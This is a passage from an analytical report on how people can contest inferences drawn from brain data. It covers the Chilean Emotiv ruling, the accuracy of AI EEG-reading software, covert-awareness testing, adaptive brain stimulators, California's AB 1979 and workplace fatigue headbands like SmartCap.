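The best-known court case about consumer brain data was about how a company handled a user's recordings, not about a wrong inference. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator who had promoted the country's neurorights amendment, bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for another licence. He complained of risks such as hacking, re-identification and commercial reuse. Emotiv replied that he had agreed to its terms and that it used anonymised data for research.

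Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi in August 2023. It held that research use needed specific consent, and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Girardi never claimed that the headset's readings were wrong, and nobody had used them to decide anything about him, so the court had no reason to consider whether any inference was correct.

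The ruling helps someone who wants a company to stop using her recordings. The driver contesting an alert needs the provider to keep hers for now, because they are her best evidence that the band had slipped. She should ask for a copy first, and for deletion after the challenge ends.

### Why appeal statistics mislead

Suppose each of the 49 false alerts from the earlier 1,000 checks concerns a different worker. If five of these workers appeal and four win, the reversal rate is 80%, but 45 errors stand, one from the lost appeal and 44 from workers who never appealed.

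Both the provider and its critics can misuse these figures. The provider can advertise an error rate of 0.4%, counting only the four errors proven in 1,000 checks. A critic can claim, based on appeals, that 80% of alerts are wrong. The true share is 73%, but the critic's figure is close only by chance, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal.

Improving the procedure can also worsen the reversal rate. Suppose the depot simplifies its form, protects people from retaliation, and gets 30 appeals from the same 49 workers.

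| | Difficult procedure | Easier procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged workers | 49 | 49 |
| Appeals | 5 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 4 | 18 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors that stand | 45 | 31 |

A manager who looked only at the reversal rate might conclude that the headband had improved when only the mix of people appealing had changed. A fall in appeals is just as ambiguous, because workers stop appealing both when alerts are accurate and when they have given up.

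To find out how many errors remain, the depot has to check alerts that nobody contested. If no correctly flagged worker appealed, the first case leaves 62 uncontested alerts, of which 44 are false. A full review of 20 of them, chosen at random, would find about 14 false alerts if the depot had kept enough independent evidence to tell. The depot should publish that figure next to the number of appeals, the time they took and the share of affected workers who knew they could appeal.

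### Challenging as a group

Some errors are almost impossible to detect from a single case. In the earlier example, a tenth of the checks came from drivers for whom the headband's specificity was only 77%. A driver in this group with ten wakeful checks would get about two false alerts on average, which could easily be bad luck. The group's 98 wakeful checks would produce about 23 false alerts, whereas the advertised specificity implies about five.

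Horiuchi argues for collective oversight where a practice affects a whole workforce, school or insured group, because a competent institution can examine patterns that individual complaints cannot reveal. A union, a works council or a regulator could provide this oversight. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can also ask a suitable non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and EU countries may let such a body act without being asked.

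A group needs other people's results to prove its case, and those people may not want to share their brain data. Usually the counts of checks, alerts and confirmed errors, or similar figures for each group, are enough, and no recordings are needed. Small groups are harder to protect, because a count for three drivers may identify them. The method in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could help, since it covers third parties' data as well as trade secrets. The company would give the protected information to the authority or court, which would decide what to release.

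The remedy can help people who never complained. If the depot withdrew every alert about the badly served group, it would remove about 23 of the 49 false alerts, whereas the five individual appeals removed four. It would probably also withdraw about two correct alerts, so those drivers would need some other protection, such as a reaction test before each shift.

Individuals should still be able to bring their own challenges. Most workers may be happy with a headband that works for them, and their representatives may accept a threshold that gives three colleagues false alerts every week. A group challenge also cannot establish that a particular driver was parked at 14:10.

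## Applying the safeguards to clinical decisions

A driver who contests an alert can say that she was parked at 14:10, but some hospital patients cannot speak, and an inference from their brain activity may affect whether doctors keep them alive. Hospitals do have better reviewers than the depot, because a neurologist can read the recording herself and order other tests. How much the safeguards can achieve depends on whether the system is software that reads EEGs for epilepsy, a test for awareness in unresponsive patients, or an implant that adjusts its own stimulation.

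### AI that reads EEGs for epilepsy

Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures. Doctors diagnose it mainly from accounts of the attacks and use an EEG recorded between attacks as supporting evidence. They look for epileptiform discharges, brief sharp waves that are much more common in people with epilepsy than in others. The software looks for the same waves, so its output describes the recording, and the neurologist still has to infer whether the patient has epilepsy.

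That further inference can go wrong in both directions. A first routine EEG, which takes about half an hour, shows no epileptiform discharges in roughly half of people with epilepsy, so a correct "normal" label does not rule out the disease. The opposite mistake is to take a harmless wave as a sign of epilepsy. The medical news site MDedge quotes researchers who call this the most common cause of misdiagnosed epilepsy. Someone misdiagnosed may take drugs for years and lose their driving licence.

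SCORE-AI, from the Norwegian company Holberg EEG, is a good starting point because its developers published a large test. In *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a model that could interpret a whole routine EEG, whereas earlier models only separated normal from abnormal recordings or looked for epileptiform activity. SCORE-AI labels an EEG as normal or abnormal, then sorts abnormalities by whether they are epileptiform and how widely they spread. According to HealthDay's *AI Model for Interpretation of EEGs Similar to Human Experts* (2023), 17 experts annotated the 30,493 recordings in the development set. The researchers then tested the model on three other sets, of 100, 9,785 and 60 EEGs.

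In the two larger test sets, the correct answer was whatever experts had seen in the same EEG, so a high score means that the model agrees with experts. The set of 60 is a harder test, because the correct answer came from video and EEG recordings of the patients' actual attacks. NeurologyLive reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Reader | Epilepsy cases flagged | Non-cases left unflagged | Overall accuracy |
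|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE-AI | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 88.3% |
| Majority of three experts | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 83.3% |

SCORE-AI missed two more cases than the experts and raised five fewer false alarms. It therefore classified three more recordings correctly, which is too few to show that it is better. Two older programs, encevis and Persyst, flagged nearly every case but had lower accuracy, so they must have raised more false alarms. Readers also need to know which test set a figure comes from. The review *Rewiring the brain* (2026) attributes these results to a multicentre set, but 88.3% is 53 out of 60 recordings and cannot come from a set of 100.

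Half of the 60 patients had epilepsy, far more than in most clinics. Suppose SCORE-AI kept the same error rates among 1,000 people referred after fainting, 5% of whom have epilepsy. It would correctly flag about 43 people with epilepsy and wrongly flag 95 without it, so only 31% of its flags would be right. In a clinic for first seizures where 40% of patients have epilepsy, 85% of its flags would be right. A hospital should print on the report the percentage of flags expected to be right in its own clinic.

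#### Validation outside the original hospitals

*Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence* (Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues, 2024) tested an unchanged version of SCORE-AI on EEGs from 104 patients in a different region, recorded with different equipment. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 94% for three experts. Among the normal EEGs, it misclassified four of the 14 that contained harmless but unusual waveforms and three of the other 38. That difference could be due to chance, but neurologists make the same kind of mistake, so a reviewer should check these waveforms most carefully.

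Holberg EEG paid for the infrastructure of the original study, as Tveit and colleagues disclose, and two of the researchers on the external validation worked for the company. These ties give a hospital a reason to run the software on a few hundred of its own past EEGs before relying on it, though they don't make the results wrong.

The results also apply only to routine recordings. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (2025) notes that the developers left out newborns and critically ill patients. Emergency teams often use headsets with few electrodes, and *From prehospital care to the emergency department* (2026) warns that good results with a full set of electrodes do not carry over to these headsets. According to the review, responsible use requires testing at each site, recalibration and continued monitoring.

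There is less evidence for emergency software. The 2026 study *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* looked at prolonged seizure activity, which can damage the brain if untreated. There was only one recording in which more than 90% of the experts agreed that this activity was present, and only four in which more than 60% agreed. With one clear case, measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. The study also found reduced specificity and raised the question of how the software would influence less experienced readers.

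#### What a neurologist can check in the trace

A neurologist can learn a lot from the raw signal, unlike a depot supervisor, who learns almost nothing from it. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology lists six features of a genuine epileptiform discharge. The wave has a sharp peak and two or three phases. It is longer or shorter than the surrounding waves, its two sides slope differently, and a slow wave follows it. It interrupts the background rhythm, and its voltages across the scalp fit a source in the brain. Signals from a twitching muscle or a loose electrode usually lack the last feature, because they affect the electrodes in a pattern that no patch of brain could produce.

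She can also check whether the patient was drowsy, since many harmless sharp waves appear as people fall asleep. *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG* (2013), the reporting standard SCORE-AI is named after, has separate headings for drowsiness, artefacts and "patterns of uncertain significance". SCORE-AI has no category for such uncertain patterns, so the neurologist has to record that doubt herself. *Seminar in Epileptology* (2025) notes that a specialist still has to vet and interpret the results of automated EEG processing.

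To check a flag, the clinician needs the stretches of recording that produced it, and she should read the trace before she sees the label. Her reading still relies on the same thirty minutes of recording that the software used, so independent evidence has to come from a witness, a phone video of an attack, an EEG during sleep, or several days of video monitoring. If this evidence contradicts the flag, the flag should not decide the diagnosis.

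### Contesting an AI diagnosis

The patient in this case can speak for herself, but she needs to know what to ask. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis effectively. They derive 13 pieces of information that patients need for this and group them under four dimensions. Applied to SCORE-AI, the dimensions might work like this:

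| Dimension | What the patient can ask | What the hospital should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | What did the software use about me, and was it any good? | The EEG, her age and her sex, and how much of the recording was usable |
| Bias | Does it work for people like me? | Results by age group, medication and type of epilepsy, with the number of people tested |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Missed cases and false alarms, and the share of flags that are right in this clinic |
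| Division of labour | What did the software do, and what did the doctor do? | Who read the trace, whether they saw the label first, and who made the diagnosis |

The model uses the patient's age and sex, which *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* (2026) mentions in describing the design. This detail is easy to overlook, but a patient whose record contains the wrong date of birth could fairly ask for a new analysis.

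Ploug and Holm present contestability as a weaker demand than full explainability, since a patient can challenge a diagnosis without understanding the network's calculations. They also deny that contestability holds AI to an unfairly higher standard than doctors. The division of labour between doctor and AI is the most useful of the four dimensions. A patient who hears "your neurologist diagnosed epilepsy" cannot know whether the neurologist studied the trace or signed a finished report unless someone tells her.

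Information alone does not give the patient anyone to appeal to. In a 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm argued for a right to a second opinion on AI diagnoses. A second opinion adds little if the second hospital runs the same software and its doctor sees the AI's result first. The patient should therefore ask for the original recording and have another neurologist read it without seeing that result.

A short statement in the report would cover most of what the patient needs: "Software flagged sharp waves over the left temple. Dr Berg read the trace first and agrees. This finding supports a diagnosis of epilepsy but does not prove it. You can have the recording for a second opinion."

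### Looking for awareness in patients who do not respond

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but do nothing when a doctor asks them to squeeze a hand. They may be unaware, or they may understand the request and be unable to move. Doctors look for small signs of awareness with a standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. Schnakers and colleagues (2009) applied it to 44 patients whose medical teams considered them unaware, and found signs of consciousness in 18.

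Brain recordings can reveal awareness that even this examination misses. In one EEG test, staff repeatedly ask the patient to keep opening and closing her hand, and then to stop. A machine-learning model predicts from the EEG which instruction she has just heard. If its predictions are clearly better than chance, this suggests that she is following the instructions in her head. In an fMRI test, the patient might be asked to imagine playing tennis and then rest. When a patient responds in this way without any visible movement, researchers call it cognitive motor dissociation.

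In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, the largest study of this dissociation, Bodien and colleagues (2024) examined 353 adults at six centres with the bedside scale and with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) had a response that fMRI or EEG detected. These patients tended to be younger, to have had a traumatic injury, and to have been injured longer ago.

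The 25% figure should not be applied to every intensive care unit. Half of the participants had the bedside examination more than about eight months after their injury, and patients who reach a research centre differ from those who die in the first week. Claassen and colleagues (2019) tested 104 unresponsive patients much earlier, typically four days after injury, and found brain responses in 16 (15%).

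#### Why a negative result proves little

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on the scan or EEG, so the test missed the other 69. Some may have been asleep or sedated. Others may have had poor hearing, damage to the language areas of the brain, or too little stamina to imagine the same action repeatedly.

Suppose 30 of 100 unresponsive patients are aware, and the test detects 38% of them but wrongly finds a response in 5% of the other 70. About 85 patients will then test negative, and about 19 of them will be aware. A negative result therefore lowers the chance of awareness only from 30% to 22%, which is too little to rule it out. The test report should read "no response detected in this session", and never "patient unaware".

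A second negative test would lower the chance to about 15% if the errors were independent, but a deaf patient will fail every spoken test. A retest should therefore change something, such as the time of day, the task or the sedation.

A positive result is stronger evidence, but it can also be wrong. Cruse and colleagues reported in 2011 that three of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative could follow commands on EEG. Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013 and argued that the responses were not statistically reliable, partly because EEG segments recorded close together resemble each other. A centre that reports awareness should therefore state how it ruled out chance, and another analyst should be able to repeat the calculation.

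#### How withdrawing life support hides mistakes

Doctors often use the outlook for recovery to advise families on whether to continue life support. If doctors withdraw it, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

Suppose doctors predict that 100 patients will never recover, but 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. The hospital withdraws life support from 90 of the patients, chosen without regard to who would have recovered, and all 90 die. Two of the other ten recover. The hospital's records show only two recoveries among the 100 patients, so the doctors appear to have been 98% accurate, although only 80 of their 100 predictions were correct. A model trained on those records will learn the same mistake and will look just as accurate when tested on them.

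Withdrawal of life support is common enough for these safeguards to matter. Turgeon and colleagues (2011) followed 720 patients with severe traumatic brain injury at six Canadian centres. Of the 228 who died, 70% died after life support was withdrawn, and this share ranged from 45% to 87% across centres. Such large differences suggest that a patient's outcome depends partly on the hospital.

A provider of prognostic software should therefore disclose how many patients in its data died after doctors withdrew treatment, and report accuracy separately for patients whose treatment continued. Even that group is not representative, because doctors chose whom to keep treating. Data from hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment would be better evidence.

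A missing brain response does not justify predicting that a patient has no hope of recovery. In the study by Claassen and colleagues, 14% of patients without an early brain response could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day one year later, compared with 44% of those who had one.

#### How relatives can ask for a retest

The patient cannot contest the result, so a surrogate has to. This may be a relative, someone the patient appointed, or a guardian. The hospital should explain covert awareness without waiting for questions, because few families have heard of it. A surrogate can then ask for:

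1. repeated bedside examinations by a trained assessor, on different days and at different times, with a relative present
2. a check for deafness, language damage, sedatives and hidden seizures
3. an fMRI or EEG test, or a repeat with a different task
4. a second opinion from a specialist outside the treating team
5. a pause in irreversible decisions until these are done

Few hospitals offer the third item. Because a patient on a ventilator is hard to move, a local team can sometimes record the EEG and send the file to a specialist centre for analysis. The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline recommends classifying a patient by the best result from bedside examination, EEG or imaging. Under this rule, a negative scan does not override a relative's video of the patient following a command.

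If the hospital refuses, the family can go to its ethics committee and, in many countries, to a court. British professional guidance from 2018 calls for an independent second opinion before doctors withdraw tube feeding from someone in a prolonged disorder of consciousness. The UK Supreme Court ruled that year, in *An NHS Trust v Y*, that such cases need not go to court when the family and doctors agree and have followed the guidance, but that disagreements still should. A court may therefore never review a case in which everybody agreed because nobody knew that a better test existed.

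Surrogates can also be wrong about what the patient wants. Bariffi (2026), in *Mind, machine, and the law*, points out that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities favours helping people to make their own decisions over having others decide for them. If a test finds awareness, staff should therefore try to communicate with the patient before turning to the family. Monti and colleagues (2010) communicated with one patient, who answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining one of two activities. But a patient who can correctly answer a question about a relative's name may still be unable to weigh up a decision about life support.

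Finding that a patient is aware also does not settle whether to continue treatment. Some people have stated in advance that they would not want to live in this condition, and being aware may make it worse for them. The test can correct a mistake about whether the patient is aware, but the surrogate still has to work out what the patient would choose.

### Implants that adjust their own stimulation

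Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. A conventional device delivers them at a constant strength. An adaptive device changes the strength as brain activity changes, typically like this:

1. The electrodes record activity near the stimulated area.
2. The device measures the strength of beta rhythms, which tend to rise when movement is slow and stiff.
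3. If the measurement goes above an upper threshold, the device increases the current. If it falls below a lower threshold, the device reduces it.
4. The current stays between a minimum and a maximum that a clinician has set.

For epilepsy, a device implanted in the skull monitors the brain for activity that tends to precede or begin the patient's seizures, then sends short bursts of stimulation to interrupt it. A clinician chooses which patterns trigger the stimulation.

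Many of these devices hardly use AI, since they only compare one rhythm with two thresholds. Research devices use more of it. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues describe one that feeds up to eight measurements into a machine-learning classifier. Clinicians cannot oversee either kind by approving each decision, because a device that re-evaluated its setting every ten seconds would make 8,640 decisions a day.

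#### What trials and approvals show

The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, shortly after European clearance. The main evidence came from the ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart and colleagues published later that year. The trial tested whether adaptive stimulation would work about as well as constant stimulation in 68 participants who were already doing well on the latter. With two thresholds, 91% of participants met the target for hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements, compared with 79% with a single threshold. Participants knew they were receiving adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have affected what they recorded in their diaries.

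In a smaller but more rigorous trial, Oehrn and colleagues (2024) switched four patients between personalised adaptive stimulation and their best constant setting without telling them which was on. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. This shows that it can work, but four patients are too few to establish how often it will.

American regulators approved NeuroPace's responsive stimulator in 2013 for adults with epilepsy whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain and are not controlled by drugs. In its main trial, 191 people received the implant, and seizures fell by 38% in those with stimulation switched on and 17% in those with it off. The company then tested it in 87 people with generalised epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. It reported in 2025 that this trial had met its safety goal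 but missed its main effectiveness goal. Approval for one type of epilepsy is therefore weak evidence that a device works for another.

All of these trials assessed the treatment over weeks or months, so none could show that a particular adjustment was right. Buthut, Starke and colleagues (2024) report in *HYBRIDMINDS* a neurologist's warning that electrical artefacts can disturb the signal, that brain signals vary between patients, and that emotions and non-movement symptoms also affect how well treatment works.

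#### Oversight without approving each decision

With any closed-loop device, clinicians can exercise judgement only before or after it runs, so only the patient can step in while it is running.

| Control | What it should do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Keep stimulation within a range that the clinician has tested on this patient, including while she walks and talks | Clinician |
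| Logs | Record the signal, each change in stimulation, and any gap or fault, with the time | Manufacturer |
| Alarms | Warn of a broken electrode, a low battery, or stimulation stuck at its maximum | Manufacturer, with a named clinic to respond |
| Override | Let the patient return to a known safe setting | Patient |
| Scheduled review | Compare the log with symptoms, and adjust the thresholds | Clinician and patient |

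The limits on the device's settings protect the patient most, because they hold even when the algorithm is wrong. If every setting in the range is tolerable, a mistaken adjustment causes discomfort rather than injury. However, a narrow range also restricts how much the device can help.

The safe setting for an override depends on the disease. Switching stimulation off abruptly can bring severe Parkinson's symptoms back, so the better fallback is the constant setting that worked before. A person with the epilepsy device can pause stimulation by holding a magnet over it. Patients should practise the override in the clinic, because someone in trouble may be too stiff or confused to learn it then.

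The epilepsy device can store only a few minutes of recordings and overwrites old ones, so a patient who wants to query an event should upload the data soon afterwards. The dashboard that Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues propose would help with such queries by showing time-stamped brain signals next to the patient's activity and stimulation settings.

Suppose a patient's wife says that he has become reckless since the clinic switched on adaptive mode. Beta rhythms don't measure recklessness, so the log may look normal. In a conference talk summarised by Buthut and colleagues, the philosopher Fred Gilbert described patients whose emotions, impulse control or sense of self changed after deep brain stimulation. A patient may not notice such a change himself, so scheduled reviews should include someone who lives with him.

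The clinic can investigate such a complaint with a small version of Oehrn's experiment. Every week or two, the clinic switches the patient between adaptive and constant stimulation without telling him or his wife which is on, and both keep a diary. If the recklessness repeatedly appears with the adaptive setting over several switches, they have a strong case for changing that setting. This evidence would support their challenge better than an argument about whether the device read one rhythm correctly.

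Reviews should also take place after any change in medication, new electrode fault or software update. Parkinson's drugs lower beta rhythms, so thresholds that suited the old dose may be wrong for the new one.

### California's law on clinicians' judgement

California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds section 22758.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026).

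They also may not use AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. A clinical decision support system is an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. AI tools that read EEGs or test for awareness fit this definition.

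A hospital that sent out AI-written EEG diagnoses with no doctor involved would probably break the law. How the law applies to adaptive stimulators is less clear. The more natural reading is that the clinician makes the treatment decision by setting the limits and the device carries it out. But one could also argue that the device independently chooses a treatment each time it changes the current, and the act doesn't address the point. Tight limits and a documented review would help a clinic defend the first reading.

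The main duty's weakness is that a professional can retain the ability to exercise judgement without using it. A neurologist who signs 60 AI reports an hour without opening a single trace still has the ability to disagree. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes a stricter April version of the bill, which required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on it. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". A later amendment softened "ensure" to "reasonable steps" and dropped the rule against relying solely on the output.

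Summaries can hide these changes. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the April bill than to the act. The phrase "reasonable steps" still has some force, because a hospital that gives neurologists no access to the raw trace, or only a minute for each EEG, would struggle to show that it had taken any.

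The governor vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have filled part of the gap. It would have banned retaliation against staff for following or rejecting a system's output, and stopped developers from escaping liability by blaming a professional who failed to override it. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that it would also have required written notice to staff that they may override the system. According to Holland & Knight, the governor objected that its test for liability was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. A neurologist whose manager thinks she overrides the software too often therefore gets no express protection from AB 1979.

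The section gives patients no right to learn that AI read their EEG, to receive an explanation or to get a second opinion. The medical boards handle violations by doctors, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. SB 503, signed at the same time, helps with disclosure to hospitals. Holland & Knight reports that it requires developers to document the training data, how well those data represent different groups, performance and foreseeable risks, and requires hospitals to monitor the effects.

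It is unclear how much the bill will change in practice. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports, citing the Mercury News, that spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' union behind it gave no example of an existing AI use that the bill would ban. The state's hospital and medical associations became neutral after the author narrowed the wording. The author also conceded, in a statement quoted by the Medical Board of California, that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea".

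### Does extra review delay useful care?

Hospitals and technology companies have a serious objection to such rules. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a California Hospital Association letter about an earlier version of the bill, Farouk (2026) argues that AI saves lives by detecting cancer early and warning that a patient is deteriorating. Some of that benefit would be delayed if a doctor had to check everything first.

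For EEGs, human review need not cause delays, because software can change the order in which a neurologist reads the recordings. Suppose 200 recordings are waiting, 40 of them with epileptiform discharges, and she reads ten a day. If she reads them in random order, those 40 patients wait 10.5 days on average. If software with SCORE-AI's error rates picks out about 51 recordings to read first, including 35 of the 40, those 35 patients wait about three days on average. The other five wait about 13 days instead of 10.5, but she still reads their EEGs.

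If the hospital stops reading the unflagged EEGs to save money, five patients in the example would get a false "normal" that nobody checks. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* (2026) suggests that SCORE-AI and a similar system, SpikeNet, are particularly good at identifying EEGs without epileptiform abnormalities, which makes it tempting to stop reading them. A hospital that does so should still read a random sample of the unflagged EEGs and tell patients when only software has read theirs.

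In places with no neurologist to read EEGs, requiring one would leave patients with no result, and a provisional AI reading may well be better than that. A local doctor could use it to decide which patients to refer or which recordings to send to a specialist elsewhere. The doctor should be more hesitant to prescribe years of medication based on the AI reading alone, since in most cases that decision can wait for the specialist's answer.

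In an emergency, treatment should come first. If an unconscious patient has been convulsing and the software flags continuing seizures, a doctor should not delay the first dose of medicine until an expert has read the EEG. The expert's reading matters more before the next step, which may be deep sedation and a ventilator.

Delay does harm in decisions about life support too. A patient who would have refused treatment has to endure more of it, and her family waits in distress. She may also become stable enough to breathe without a ventilator, so the easiest way of allowing her to die is no longer available. Relatives may then regret having asked for more time.

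A time-limited trial of treatment is the fairest option. The doctors and the surrogate agree on an end date, the examinations to complete by then, and what each result would mean given the patient's known wishes. A few weeks is often enough to reduce sedation and repeat the tests. If the patient left a clear refusal of treatment that applies whether or not she is aware, retesting would not change the decision, and the hospital should not make her wait for it.

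## Applying the safeguards at work

A patient can usually refuse a brain recording, which her doctor makes to help her, but a worker who refuses may lose her job, and her employer may want the recording for reasons unrelated to her health. Safeguards at work therefore have to catch errors and stop employers from using a result for more than the evidence supports. How urgent this is depends on which products employers already use and which ones companies have only advertised.

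### What employers use

The best-documented product is SmartCap, an EEG headband for drivers and machine operators that fits inside a cap or hard hat. CalMatters reports that it tracks alertness in trucking and mining. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a 2024 case study for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes an unnamed headband whose history and design match SmartCap's. In 2012 a mine made this headband compulsory for the operators of its 83 haul trucks. A display in the cab shows the driver a fatigue level. If the level stays at 4, the highest shown, for two minutes, the system alerts the employer, who decides what to do.

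Emotiv, the company in the Chilean case, sells earbuds with EEG sensors, including the MN8, which scores attention and stress. According to CalMatters, the company says SAP used its technology to personalise training, Dell to schedule breaks, and the property company JLL to study office layouts. Emotiv's chief commercial officer called all three projects experiments, so they are evidence that employers are interested in the technology, but not that they use it routinely.

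The evidence for other uses is thinner. CalMatters qualifies its account of the Chinese power company with the word "reportedly". It says brain data could make discriminatory hiring possible, but does not report that any employer has done this. Some hiring tests advertised as "neuroscience-based" are computer games that record clicks, not brain activity.

| Use | Evidence that employers do it | Evidence that it works |
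|---|---|---|
| SmartCap in mining and trucking | Strong | Limited, mostly from laboratories |
| Emotiv earbuds in offices | Moderate for trials, from the company's own account | Weak, because the same account gives no error rates |
| Brain monitoring at a Chinese power company | Weak | None in the news account |
| Brain data in hiring | Weak, since CalMatters raises it only as a risk | Weak, for reasons the hiring example below explains |

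### How well SmartCap detects sleepiness

Rajaratnam and Howard (2011), in *Evaluation of the SmartCap technology*, tested the headband on 21 healthy volunteers who had spent only four hours in bed. The volunteers sat in a dark, quiet room for up to 40 minutes and pressed a button each time they saw a light that flashed every three seconds. Four misses in a row strongly suggest that someone briefly fell asleep, so the researchers counted any minute with such a run as severely sleepy. Of the 23 usable recordings, the developers used 12 to train the algorithm, which left 11 for the test.

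SmartCap Technologies' *Fatigue Levels*, a paper from the headband's maker, describes the level 4 result as "94.7% accurate", but that figure is the sensitivity, the share of severely sleepy minutes the headband detected. The researchers' tables imply that only 19 of the 304 minutes were severely sleepy, and that the headband caught 18 of them but also raised 51 false alerts. It therefore classified about 83% of all minutes correctly, while a headband that never raised an alert would have classified 94% correctly.

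The result also depends heavily on the definition of sleepiness. The researchers repeated the analysis, counting any minute with four misses as sleepy, whether or not the misses came in a row. The same 69 alerts then look much better, but the headband fails to detect a third of the sleepy minutes.

| What counts as a sleepy minute | Sleepy minutes | Detected | Missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
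|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four misses in a row | 19 | 18 | 1 | 51 | 26% |
| Four misses in total | 73 | 48 | 25 | 21 | 70% |

Both rows probably overstate the headband's accuracy. The volunteers sat still, and the researchers excluded people whose signal was unusable for most of the session. The developers also corrected an error in the algorithm after comparing its scores with the test results, but told the researchers they had not used those results to build the new version. Rajaratnam and Howard do not say whether any volunteer contributed to both the training and the test recordings, which could have caused the data leakage described earlier. They addressed their report to CRC Mining, which ran the algorithm, and did not name a funder. With the first row's error rates and the depot's 2% prevalence, only about 10% of alerts would be right.

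*SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015), a letter from the maker's chief technology officer, relays two favourable findings from a University of Chile assessment for a mine owned by Codelco, the Chilean copper company. The signal resembled a clinical EEG, and fatigue levels across a workforce rose and fell with the time of day as expected.

The assessment itself is less favourable. Its researchers calculated from the 2011 figures that 74% to 80% of alerts could be false, depending on the threshold. They added that this estimate doesn't transfer directly to a mine, because the product combines several readings before it raises an alarm, and because an alarm may correctly warn of a risk even if the driver is still responding. They also compared two night-shift operators with very different fatigue levels, but could not tell whether one was less fit to work or simply had different brain rhythms.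 An employer would need to know this before acting against either of them.

Bongers acknowledged in *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* that laboratory validation studies of these technologies are rarely independent and that no standard method exists for validating them in the field.

Newer research on other equipment leaves the same gap. In *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees*, Morrone (2025) found that slow brain rhythms grew stronger during reaction tests when the trainees were short of sleep. The effect was modest, and if the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of readings after lost sleep would be no higher than the rested ones. *Reliability of EEG Measures in Driving Fatigue* reports that some of these measures are much more repeatable than others over a long interval, and that repeatability also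 varies widely by brain region.

### Reaction tests, cameras and rotas

SmartCap's developers used reaction tests to decide which training recordings to label as drowsy, so the headband is designed to predict the result of a test that the depot could run itself. Reaction tests measure slow responses directly and involve no brain data. But a driver can't take one while she is driving, which is when the headband works, and she may be alert during the test but drowsy an hour later.

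Cameras share that advantage. They commonly measure the proportion of time that the eyelids are almost closed. SmartCap Technologies, a competitor, argues that glare, dust and poor lighting make cameras unreliable, which is plausible. In a 1998 study for the US government, Dinges and colleagues kept 14 people awake for 42 hours and compared six measures with lapses on a reaction test. Eyelid closure tracked the lapses better than either of the two EEG methods. Both technologies have changed since then, so a buyer should ask for a direct comparison on the same drivers.

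An employer can prevent fatigue with a better rota instead of detecting it. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule than on one without very long shifts. But a larger trial in children's intensive care, published in 2020, found more errors on the shorter shifts, apparently because each doctor had more patients. A depot that shortens its night shifts should therefore not make its drivers fit the same deliveries into less time.

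### From an alert to a disciplinary file

Suppose the invented headband raises an alert at 02:40 about a driver on the motorway. The supervisor phones her, and she pulls into a service area and fails the reaction test. The chance that she is drowsy is now about 66%. The depot takes her off duty for the night. A few weeks later, one manager wants to move her to day routes and another wants to put the alert in her disciplinary file.

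| | Stand-down with pay | Move to day routes | Disciplinary file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The depot's claim** | She may be drowsy now | She is often too tired to drive at night | She did something wrong |
| **What the reviewer checks** | Reaction test, phone call, quality of the recording | Tests over several weeks, the rota, results of colleagues on the same rota | Whether she knew she was unfit, what her supervisor told her to do, what she did |
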